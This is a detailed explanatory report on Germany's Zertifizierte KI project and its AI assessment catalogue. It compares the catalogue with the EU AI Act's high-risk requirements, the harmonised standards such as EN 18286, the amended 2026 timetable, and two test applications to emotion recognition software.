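# Zertifizierte KI and the EU AI Act: the assessment catalogue, harmonised standards and conformity assessment

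## The project and the law it prepared for

Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI") is a German research project that develops methods for testing AI systems and works to turn those methods into standards, so that test results for different systems become comparable. Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute for applied AI and data analysis in Sankt Augustin near Bonn, coordinates it. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia funds it through its economics ministry as a "flagship project" of KI.NRW, the platform the state set up at the end of 2018 to promote AI. Work began in March 2021, one month before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which makes certain assessments compulsory. The project's partners had therefore planned their tests before they could know what those assessments would require.

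*Certified AI*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists as partners the University of Cologne, with a chair of criminal law and legal philosophy; the University of Bonn, with one chair in computer science and another in philosophy; RWTH Aachen, with a chair in innovation and strategy; and DIN itself. DIN helps run "user circles", in which companies and other interested parties discuss results and try them out on real use cases, and is meant to carry suitable results into European and international standardisation. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's national cybersecurity authority, is an associated partner, as are about 25 organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade. The project was due to end in February 2026 but now runs until December 2026.

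### From a planned catalogue to a flagship project

The plan for a test catalogue predates the project. Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI announced in May 2019, at a national IT security congress in Bonn, that they would write one for AI applications. According to the press release, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), they wanted concrete quality and security standards that technical testing organisations could use to judge AI applications. The plan also had an industrial motive. Andreas Pinkwart, then economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, hoped that certification would protect "KI made in Germany" as a mark of quality and serve as a model for Europe, and a quality seal for trustworthy AI was one of KI.NRW's central aims.

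The group included lawyers and philosophers from the start. Frauke Rostalski of Cologne led the legal work, and the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel's team played a central part. Their joint 2019 white paper, *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Cremers, Englander and colleagues), set out philosophical, ethical, legal and technical fields of action as a basis for certification. The catalogue was due in early 2020 and came out in 2021.

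On 24 November 2020, Arne Schönbohm, president of the BSI, and Stefan Wrobel, director of Fraunhofer IAIS, signed a cooperation agreement. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020) describes its aim as developing test procedures that could become a basis for technical standards. The two institutions intended the tests to cover both products and processes, meaning the AI system and the way a company builds and runs it. Zertifizierte KI was to be the first large project under the agreement. Companies would say what they needed from a test, help to set the criteria and carry out pilot assessments. Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) still reported a working group with the BSI inside the project.

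The BSI brought long experience with IT testing standards to the project and is respected by German companies, but its involvement did not turn the resulting criteria into law. Under the agreement, test procedures were to gain general acceptance through standardisation, and in 2020 nobody knew which European law those standards would support.

### Which systems the Act treats as high-risk

The Act regulates AI according to the harm that a use can cause. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the EU bans, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Legislators added AI "nudification" and child sexual abuse material in 2026, bringing the number of banned practices to nine. Providers may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet a set of requirements. Limited-risk systems carry transparency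 duties. For example, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial. The Act places no specific requirements on the many remaining systems, which pose minimal or no risk.

Nearly all of the project's interests concern high-risk systems. Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The text used here is the amended version that the law firm Osborne Clarke compiled in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

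One way an AI system can be high-risk is through product safety law. It qualifies if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if those laws also require an outside body to assess the product. The Commission gives the example of AI in a surgical robot. Since 2026, the definition of a safety component has excluded functions that only improve convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

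An AI system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists applications that can seriously affect people's lives even though no physical product is involved, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider who relies on this exception must write down the reasons before the system goes on the market, and can never use it for a system that profiles people. Because the line is hard to draw, the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and was consulting on a draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, until 23 July.

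### What a provider has to do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system. Article 17 adds a duty for the organisation behind it.

| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider identifies, evaluates and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. |
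| 10, data | Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for harmful biases and correct them. |
| 11, technical documentation | Before the system goes on the market, the provider draws up a file that demonstrates compliance and contains at least the items in Annex IV. |
| 12, record-keeping | The system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how it behaved. |
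| 13, transparency | The provider supplies instructions that tell the deployer (the person or organisation using the system) its purpose, its accuracy and its known limits. |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule its output and stop it. |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | The system must reach an appropriate level of all three and resist attacks such as the manipulation of training data. |
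| 17, quality management | The provider maintains written policies and procedures for compliance, design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. |

These articles contain almost no numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying what that means for an exam-scoring program. Article 9 requires thresholds suited to the system's purpose, which the provider has to work out. The legislators knew that measurement methods were incomplete, since Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers therefore need more specific guidance on how to test for what the law requires. The EU intends European standards to supply most of it. Zertifizierte KI has been working on the same problem with its own criteria and tools, and its assessment catalogue, which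 predates the final Act, breaks comparable requirements down into questions that an assessor can check.

### Conformity and certification

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments and notified to the Commission.

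Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. If the system follows a harmonised standard, it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and the provider has to show compliance only with the rest. A notified body then checks the result for some systems, but for many others the provider carries out the whole assessment itself.

Following a standard remains voluntary. Under Article 17, providers must document the other means by which they ensure compliance if they do not apply the harmonised standards in full or if the standards do not cover every relevant requirement. A test from the project could be one of those means. It would then count as evidence, and the provider would have to show why it is good enough.

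When Fraunhofer IAIS and the state government spoke of certification in 2019 and 2020, they meant a voluntary process. A testing organisation examines a system against agreed criteria, and the company can show the result to customers who would otherwise have to take its word. DIN's page still carries the subtitle "Certification of standard AI applications", but it describes the aim as developing and standardising test criteria, methods and tools. In a 2026 Fraunhofer IAIS white paper, Fink, Helmer and colleagues describe the project in much the same terms and do not mention a certificate in that description. The emphasis seems to have shifted since 2019 from a seal to test methods.

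Conformity assessment under the Act is a condition of access to the market. The law determines what is assessed, and at the end the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. A company that makes software for sorting job applications could pay for a voluntary test today, pass it and advertise the certificate. Once the high-risk rules apply, it would still have to complete the conformity assessment for any new system. Where the Act lets the provider assess its own system, a CE marking can appear on software that no outside body has certified. The Act also uses the word "certification" for part of what outside assessment bodies do, but its conformity assessment procedure only recognises certificates that a notified body has issued under that procedure.

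### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In 2026 the EU changed the two dates that matter most here through its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* preserves the original wording of the article on dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
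|---|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Notifying authorities and notified bodies | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates of application but puts the amendment's adoption on 29 May 2026. The amendment itself records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from the day of the vote. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

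The legislators give their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation. The standards and other guidance on how to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs. Enforcing the requirements on the original date would have raised the cost of compliance more than the legislators thought justified.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU merely gave itself more time. This is largely right for Annex III systems, whose providers gained sixteen months (Raposo counts seventeen) while the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 barely changed. For makers of regulated products, the amendment changed the rules as well as the deadlines. It took machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly,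 and the Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products in Annex I, the Commission may limit particular duties where existing product law already protects people equally well.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can go on selling that model without a conformity assessment under the Act until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

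Because of the postponement, Zertifizierte KI will end almost a year before the first providers of Annex III systems are bound by the requirements. Under the original timetable, its extension to December 2026 would have let it run for about five months after the requirements began to apply to those providers. None of its pilot assessments has been legally required, and its results will first be used in compulsory assessments after its funding has ended.

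## What the assessment catalogue covers of the Act's requirements

The assessment catalogue appeared in German in July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The English version, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), still refers to the 2021 draft. In the foreword, Andreas Pinkwart looks forward to continuing the work under Zertifizierte KI, so the catalogue is more the project's starting point than its product.

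Poretschkin and colleagues wrote that the draft's requirements for high-risk systems lacked quantitative criteria and left "a wide margin of discretion". The Commission was counting on harmonised standards to supply the detail, but Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI, published in late 2020, had shown that such standards were not yet widely available. In the meantime, the catalogue was meant to help developers build and document trustworthy systems and help assessors examine them. It was aimed particularly at high-risk systems, because the companies behind them would eventually have to prove compliance. Poretschkin and colleagues offered it as a guide to preparing that proof and did not claim that passing an assessment would satisfy the law.

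Earlier guides included the BSI's criteria catalogue for cloud-based AI services (AIC4), which covered robustness, data quality and bias, among other things. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, it neither specified what a system had to achieve in these areas nor explained how to judge whether a particular system achieved it.

### How an assessment works

The method has four steps: analyse the risks, set targets that are measurable where possible, list the measures taken over the system's life cycle, and argue that these measures meet the targets.

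The risk analysis begins with six dimensions of trustworthiness: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and "autonomy and control", which mainly concerns how people and the system divide tasks. For each dimension, the assessor rates the damage that a failure could cause as low, medium or high. A dimension rated low is not assessed further, but reliability can never be rated low, because a system whose errors did not matter could just as well produce random output. The assessor then works through narrower risk areas within the remaining dimensions. Reliability, for example, has separate areas for errors on ordinary inputs, corrupted inputs, inputs the system was never meant to handle, unrealistic estimates of uncertainty, and decline during use.

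Next, the developer turns each relevant risk into an objective with criteria for meeting it. The catalogue lists established metrics, but the developer has to choose among them, set a target range and justify both for the intended use. For example, the developer of software that sorts job applications would have to pick one of several competing definitions of fairness and decide how large a difference between groups is tolerable. Where no quantitative criterion is suitable, the developer can use a qualitative one.

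The catalogue deliberately sets no general thresholds, because the right threshold depends on how a system is used. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with a translation example from the standardisation roadmap. The BLEU score compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. The roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for doctors' letters, so a single minimum for all translation software would be too lax for the letters or too strict for the posts.

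The third step covers measures for the data, the AI component (the model and the processing directly around it), the surrounding software and the system's operation. Each measure needs documentation, a test report or a process description as evidence. Developers do not have to take every measure in the catalogue, as long as the measures they do take together reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

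In the final argument, the assessor judges each risk area, then each dimension, then the application as a whole. The assessor may accept a missed criterion if the gap is reasonably small and the developer can show that a conflict between goals makes it unavoidable. For example, publishing details of a model helps experts understand it but can also help attackers.

This flexibility lets one catalogue serve very different applications, but it leaves the decisive judgements to the assessors. Two assessors could set different thresholds for the same system and both follow the catalogue correctly. The catalogue is also limited to machine learning and generally assumes one AI component per application. A provider whose product combines several models can use it to examine each model, but would need another method to examine how they interact.

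### The six dimensions and Articles 9 to 15

The catalogue contains no article-by-article comparison with the Act. In the table below, only the rating for Article 11 rests on a statement by the catalogue's authors. The other ratings are interpretations based on the catalogue's structure and the final text of the Act. "Full" means that the catalogue addresses the article's main subjects, not that a system assessed with the catalogue complies with the article.

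| Article | Closest part of the catalogue | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Risk analysis in every dimension | Partial: the analysis concerns one application, while the Act requires a continuous process run by the provider |
| 10, data | Data measures under fairness, reliability and data protection | Partial: bias and data quality appear as separate risks, without an overall system of data governance |
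| 11, technical documentation | System profile and the records from each step | Partial, by the authors' own account |
| 12, record-keeping | Auditability, a risk area under transparency | Partial: Article 12 specifically requires automatic logs |
| 13, transparency | Transparency; informing users, under autonomy and control | Partial: the emphasis is on explaining results, while Article 13 prescribes what the instructions must contain |
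| 14, human oversight | Autonomy and control | Full |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reliability; safety and security | Full for accuracy and robustness, partial for cybersecurity, where the catalogue only supplements existing IT security standards |
| 17, quality management | No dimension | Missing: the authors refer readers to a separate Fraunhofer IAIS study on management systems |

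Each of Articles 9 to 15 has at least a partial counterpart in the catalogue. The clearest gap is Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation, whereas the catalogue mainly assesses products. The catalogue's data protection dimension also covers trade secrets, which Articles 9 to 15 do not require a provider to protect.

The table does not show that an assessor using the catalogue can skip a dimension after rating its risk low, whereas the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to comply with all seven articles. The effort this takes may vary with the system's purpose.

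### The claim about Annex IV

Poretschkin and colleagues made one precise claim about legal coverage, stating in a footnote that the catalogue covers points 1, 2, 3 and 5, and part of point 8, of the draft Act's Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. The final Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 4*, adds a new point 4, which moves every later point down by one.

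| Draft | Content | Covered, according to the authors | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description of the system | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Its elements and how the provider developed it | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | Monitoring, functioning and control | Yes | 3 |
| none | Why the performance metrics suit the system | No claim (new point) | 4 |
| 4 | Risk management system | No | 5 |
| 5 | Changes over the life cycle | Yes | 6 |
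| 6 | Harmonised standards applied, or other solutions | No | 7 |
| 7 | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity | No | 8 |
| 8 | Evaluation of performance after sale | Partly | 9 |

In the final numbering, the claim therefore concerns points 1, 2, 3 and 6, and part of point 9. It does not automatically apply to the final text, because the legislators also expanded some points, for instance by adding a description of cybersecurity measures to point 2.

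The most substantial omission is the risk management system. A developer who has followed the catalogue will have a risk analysis for the file, but still has to describe the continuous process that Article 9 requires. The missing declaration of conformity matters less, since the provider can only sign it once the assessment is complete. The catalogue covers part of the draft's point 8, but which part is not specified. It is probably the part addressed by the "control of dynamics" risk areas, which deal with changes in data and conditions during use.

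The catalogue predates the new point 4 but fits it well, because developers who use the catalogue have to justify their choice of metrics. It could also be useful under the final point 7, which requires a provider who has not applied harmonised standards to describe in detail how the system meets the requirements, and to list any other standards and technical specifications used. That description could include the measures and test results from a catalogue assessment.

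The catalogue sorts its evidence by dimension and risk area, so the evidence would need rearranging to fit Annex IV. Under Article 11 of the Act, smaller companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Makers of certain regulated products put this information and the documents required by product law in a single file. The European Commission can amend Annex IV as technology develops, so the numbering above may change.

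### Two tests on an emotion recognition system

Three researchers in Austria have applied the catalogue twice to software that recognises emotions in faces, a use that the Act classes as high-risk where it does not ban it. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, began with EmoPy, an open-source program that the art installation RIOT used to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. They rated four of the six dimensions as medium risk and examined two of them, reliability and fairness.

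EmoPy failed the assessment. For reliability, the documentation was incomplete and robustness tests were missing. For fairness, there were no metrics and no defined groups to compare. The original developers had moved on to other work, so nobody could correct these faults. The researchers had also rated transparency as low risk, so the catalogue required no further assessment of it. If a company sold such a system in the EU, the transparency requirements in Article 13 would still apply.

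Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough but slow to use. Some questions were nearly identical, and there was little guidance on how to answer them. The process relied entirely on documents and did not require direct inspection of the code. That can suit companies that want to keep their code secret, but it makes the catalogue almost unusable for projects that consist of little besides code.

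For the second test in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model so that they could change it. They treated the rebuilt version as equivalent to the original, although they report that it had about 1,700 trainable parameters and the original about 15,600. They then assessed it for reliability and fairness, improved it and assessed it again. They left out the other two medium-risk dimensions because they lacked time.

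The improved model had more than 300,000 parameters and was trained on a larger set of images labelled for gender, race and age. Its accuracy was 68.19%, compared with 53.88% for the baseline. Mean confidence rose from 27% to 78.7%, and entropy fell from 1.38 to 0.53.

The baseline's confidence and entropy were close to those of a uniform guess. The model gives a probability to each of four emotions (anger, fear, calm and surprise) and picks the most probable one. Its confidence is the probability of that emotion. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. A model that gave each emotion 25% would have a confidence of 25% and an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The baseline still chose correctly in over half of cases, because the model picks the most probable emotion even when its lead is tiny.

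The gains are real but harder to interpret than they look. The baseline accuracy comes from validation images and the later one from test images in a different, larger collection, so the two figures behind the 14-percentage-point rise are not directly comparable. The researchers also changed the training method. The baseline's loss function rewarded the pattern of the outputs regardless of their size, whereas the new one directly rewards a high probability for the correct answer, which by itself would tend to raise confidence.

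Higher confidence is an improvement only if it matches the model's accuracy. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all test images, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points, because its accuracy is only 68.19%. The catalogue has a risk area for unrealistic estimates of uncertainty, but the researchers report no test of whether confidence matched accuracy.

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model satisfied the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. They acknowledge that they were judging their own system, and an outside assessor might have been stricter. For reliability, they used a minimum accuracy of 60%. The catalogue sets no minimum, and they give no source or reason for theirs, so they presumably chose it themselves. They also do not say whether they set it before seeing the results, which matters because Article 9 requires testing against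 thresholds defined in advance. Accuracy on blurred images was 54.89%, below the minimum, but they accepted this because an operator can control blur.

The fairness verdict is weaker. Accuracy differed by 3.56 points between women and men and by up to 7.85 points between racial groups. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers had found no further training images of older people and argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. They still described the demographic gaps as acceptable in all the categories tested. The catalogue allows an assessor to accept a remaining risk in view of the intended use, and the researchers state that other uses would require a solution before certification. A pass on these terms applies to an art installation and would not support selling the model for general use.

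The exercise did expose problems that the earlier assessment had missed. In 2025 the researchers had judged from the documents that the system performed well enough within its limited purpose, and they saw how uncertain its predictions were only when they ran the rebuilt model. To answer the fairness questions, they had to obtain demographic data that the original project had never collected.

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue helps a company prepare for compliance but cannot establish that it complies. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity, and completing it does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires. This legal conclusion does not depend on the quality of their model or their threshold.

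### A mapping that starts from the final Act

The catalogue starts from the risks of an application, so its users have to work out which of the Act's articles the results support. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) starts from the Act's final text. It divides the obligations into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements and links these to 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, such as checking that a procedure exists, or a test of how the system behaves. The paper also shows whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the provider's processes or the finished product.

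One sub-requirement under Article 15, for instance, concerns accuracy and uncertainty. The matching activity tests whether the model's confidence scores agree with its performance. This test is missing from the second study of the emotion recognition system.

The mapping and the catalogue both draw on the principles for trustworthy AI that an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019. To fit these principles to the Act, Buscemi and colleagues had to add four categories: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The catalogue covers these same four areas only partly or not at all, which suggests that its gaps exist largely because it was organised around ethical principles before the law was final.

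Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the mapping with a system for detecting cyberattacks on connected vehicles, which the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing. Engineers can overrule the system's decisions, and a person checks low-confidence detections. Other entries describe what the company should do, such as switching to simpler rules if the model fails. The example shows how to organise evidence under each article, but it contains no performance figures or verdict.

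The mapping has no more legal force than the catalogue and is presented as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Some activities go beyond the Act's requirements, such as appointing an independent ethics committee. The mapping sets no thresholds. A provider could use it to check that no article has been forgotten, and use the catalogue to develop criteria and arguments for the particular system, but would still have to decide what level of performance is good enough.

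### How Fraunhofer IAIS used the catalogue later

According to Fraunhofer IAIS's web page for the English version of the *AI Assessment Catalog*, the coming AI Act will make conformity assessments compulsory for high-risk systems. The page presents the catalogue as a way to turn abstract quality standards into application-specific criteria, and offers companies advice on carrying out an assessment.

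In August 2024 Fraunhofer IAIS announced a service that addresses the organisational duties largely missing from the catalogue. Its *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024) describes a framework for AI governance and quality management, developed by a team that included Fabian Malms, the head of Zertifizierte KI. The framework begins with a workshop where the company draws up a plan. The company then assigns responsibilities, adds guidelines for assessing quality and risk to its development process, and tries them on its first applications. The institute has translated the Act's rules into more than 80 controls for different phases of development, and combines risk management with measurements of the AI system.

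Lennard Helmer, an engineer at the institute, described the result as "AI compliance by design". That promises more than the catalogue did in 2021. Because there were no harmonised standards to follow, the controls could only reflect the institute's own reading of the Act. A company that implemented all of them would still have had to show that its system met the requirements. The announcement calls the catalogue an important basis for the institute's work with the BSI on trustworthy AI, and gives it no legal status.

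A year later, the catalogue's lead author was still describing much the same problem as in 2021. In *Die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, written for German actuaries, Poretschkin (2025) pointed out that Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data without making clear what that means or when data qualify. It is also unclear which measure of fairness a provider should use when checking data for discriminatory bias. He found similar uncertainty in Articles 13 and 15. The definition of AI was also in dispute. An insurer that predicts occupational disability with logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, could argue either that the Act applies or that it doesn't. In his view, the Commission's guidelines on the definition had not settled the matter.

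Poretschkin advised companies not to wait for the harmonised standards. He said they could use existing international standards that define terms such as representativeness, together with guidelines from authorities and other organisations. Where these were not specific enough, lawyers, computer scientists and statisticians should work through concrete cases together. He did not list his own catalogue among these resources. He expected the international standards to remain useful because the European committee writing the harmonised standards planned to adapt some of them.

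## Harmonised standards and the project's route into standardisation

JTC 21 is the European committee that writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, founded it in June 2021, a month before the German edition of the catalogue came out. They name the German standardisation roadmap for AI, which the catalogue also drew on, among the documents that led them to found the committee. Danish Standards runs the secretariat, and experts join through their national standards body, which is DIN for German companies.

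### From request to citation

Since 1985, EU product law has largely set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission and the standards bodies, a standard for the AI Act goes through seven steps.

1. The Commission requests it. The first request, M/593, dates from 2023, before the Act was final. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with M/613, which follows the final text. The subjects are risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
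2. Working groups in JTC 21 write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they neither write the text nor vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment, and the national bodies vote.
4. The national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission reviews it against the Act and the request.
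7. If the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This is the citation.

Only the citation creates the presumption of conformity. A company can buy a standard after the fifth step and follow it fully, but authorities do not yet have to presume that its system conforms. Tretow (2026), writing in a German journal of European law, notes that private organisations write harmonised standards, and that these gain force in practice only once their references appear in the Official Journal.

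Once a standard has been cited, an authority that doubts a system built to it has the burden of proving that the system falls short of the Act's requirements. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to those requirements and shows how far the presumption of conformity extends. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a standard does not fully satisfy the requirements, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

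The Commission's review has become more serious since 2016, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that the Commission must monitor this work in detail. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had gone through all the drafts. The Commission's own staff will also carry out the final reviews. When it relied on outside consultants for such reviews in other fields, quality problems were often found only at the end, and standards had to go back for revision.

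### One finished standard

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard for the Act to be cited in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025 that its enquiry would start within weeks. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the two bodies adopted the text on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

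EN 18286 sets out how providers of AI systems in any sector should define, run and maintain their quality management. Its main audience is organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The standard concerns one article of the Act, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is too strong. A provider can have excellent procedures for choosing and recording accuracy thresholds and still sell a system that is not accurate enough.

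The citation also leaves a legal question open. The European Commission's 2025 request restates Article 40 of the Act, which creates the presumption of conformity, and ties that presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 covers quality management, so on a literal reading of the request, following EN 18286 would create no presumption about the quality management system. In practice, an authority would find it hard to fault a provider for following a standard that the Commission had requested, reviewed and cited for this purpose.

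The catalogue focuses on the product, so a company that has completed a catalogue assessment has done little of the work that EN 18286 describes. The AI governance framework that Fraunhofer IAIS announced in 2024 is closer to EN 18286, although it appeared two years before the standard and so could not have followed it.

The Commission decided against simply adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, because its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. This may disappoint companies that hoped to reuse a management system already certified under that standard.

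### The unfinished product standards

All the standards for the AI system itself were still drafts in July 2026. The table draws on Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The article numbers are based on the subjects of the drafts.

| Subject | Standard | Article | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
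| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | 17 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | In development, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development, July 2026 |
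| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

Robustness is missing from the table, although the Commission requested a standard for it. The Luxembourg data sheet covers only JTC 21's major projects, and none of those has robustness in its title. For accuracy, the sheet lists a draft on computer vision but none that applies to AI systems in general. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by then and was working on 35 more, so its output is larger than the table shows, but much of it serves other purposes. The published documents include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

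The catalogue is strongest on human oversight, accuracy and robustness, where harmonised standards are still missing, and weakest on quality management, where one now exists. This makes it more useful to providers for now, because they have no European standard on how to test a model against corrupted inputs. Once standards on these three subjects are published, they may supersede the catalogue's advice.

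It is uncertain how soon that will be. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, a draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 would be cited around the end of 2027, when the requirements for Annex III systems begin to apply. In March 2025, before the EU postponed the deadlines, Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel published a study of the coming standards based on interviews with 23 organisations. The interviewees' main worries were that too little time would remain between the standards and the deadline, and that compliance costs would burden smaller firms most. The postponement eases the first worry only if the standards are delayed by less than the deadline was.

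### The faster procedure and its critics

CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up the work in October 2025, when their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures, meant to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each text "for information and final comments" before public enquiry.

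The boards also decided that a standard with a positive enquiry result skips the Formal Vote and goes straight to publication. JTC 21 then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members objected, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken the principle of consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. Supporters replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that the need was urgent. CMS says the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, data sets and bias, and that consensus was proving difficult on these subjects.

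The critics seem to be right on one point: a standard published under the shortened procedure can contain mistakes that the normal procedure would have corrected in response to comments. If the Commission's review does not catch such a mistake, it can end up in a standard with legal effect. A provider that adapts its bias tests to the first version may have to change them again for the second. CMS advised its clients to expect late changes and to concentrate on measures that would still apply after them, such as data governance, risk management and bias testing.

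There is also less reason to hurry than when the boards decided, because the European Union has since postponed the high-risk rules. This leaves more time for a full procedure, though not much, given how long EN 18286 took.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The procedure drew a second complaint, about its lack of transparency. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that campaigns on lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. These demands were similar to the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

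Corporate Europe Observatory had already sought some of this information in May 2025, when it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered that it did not receive agendas and minutes "directly" and held no documents showing the affiliations. That answer is a little hard to reconcile with its later account of seven officials following JTC 21's meetings closely. The Commission also argued more broadly that standardisation is a private activity, in which it may check whether the result complies with the law but may not interfere with the technical content.

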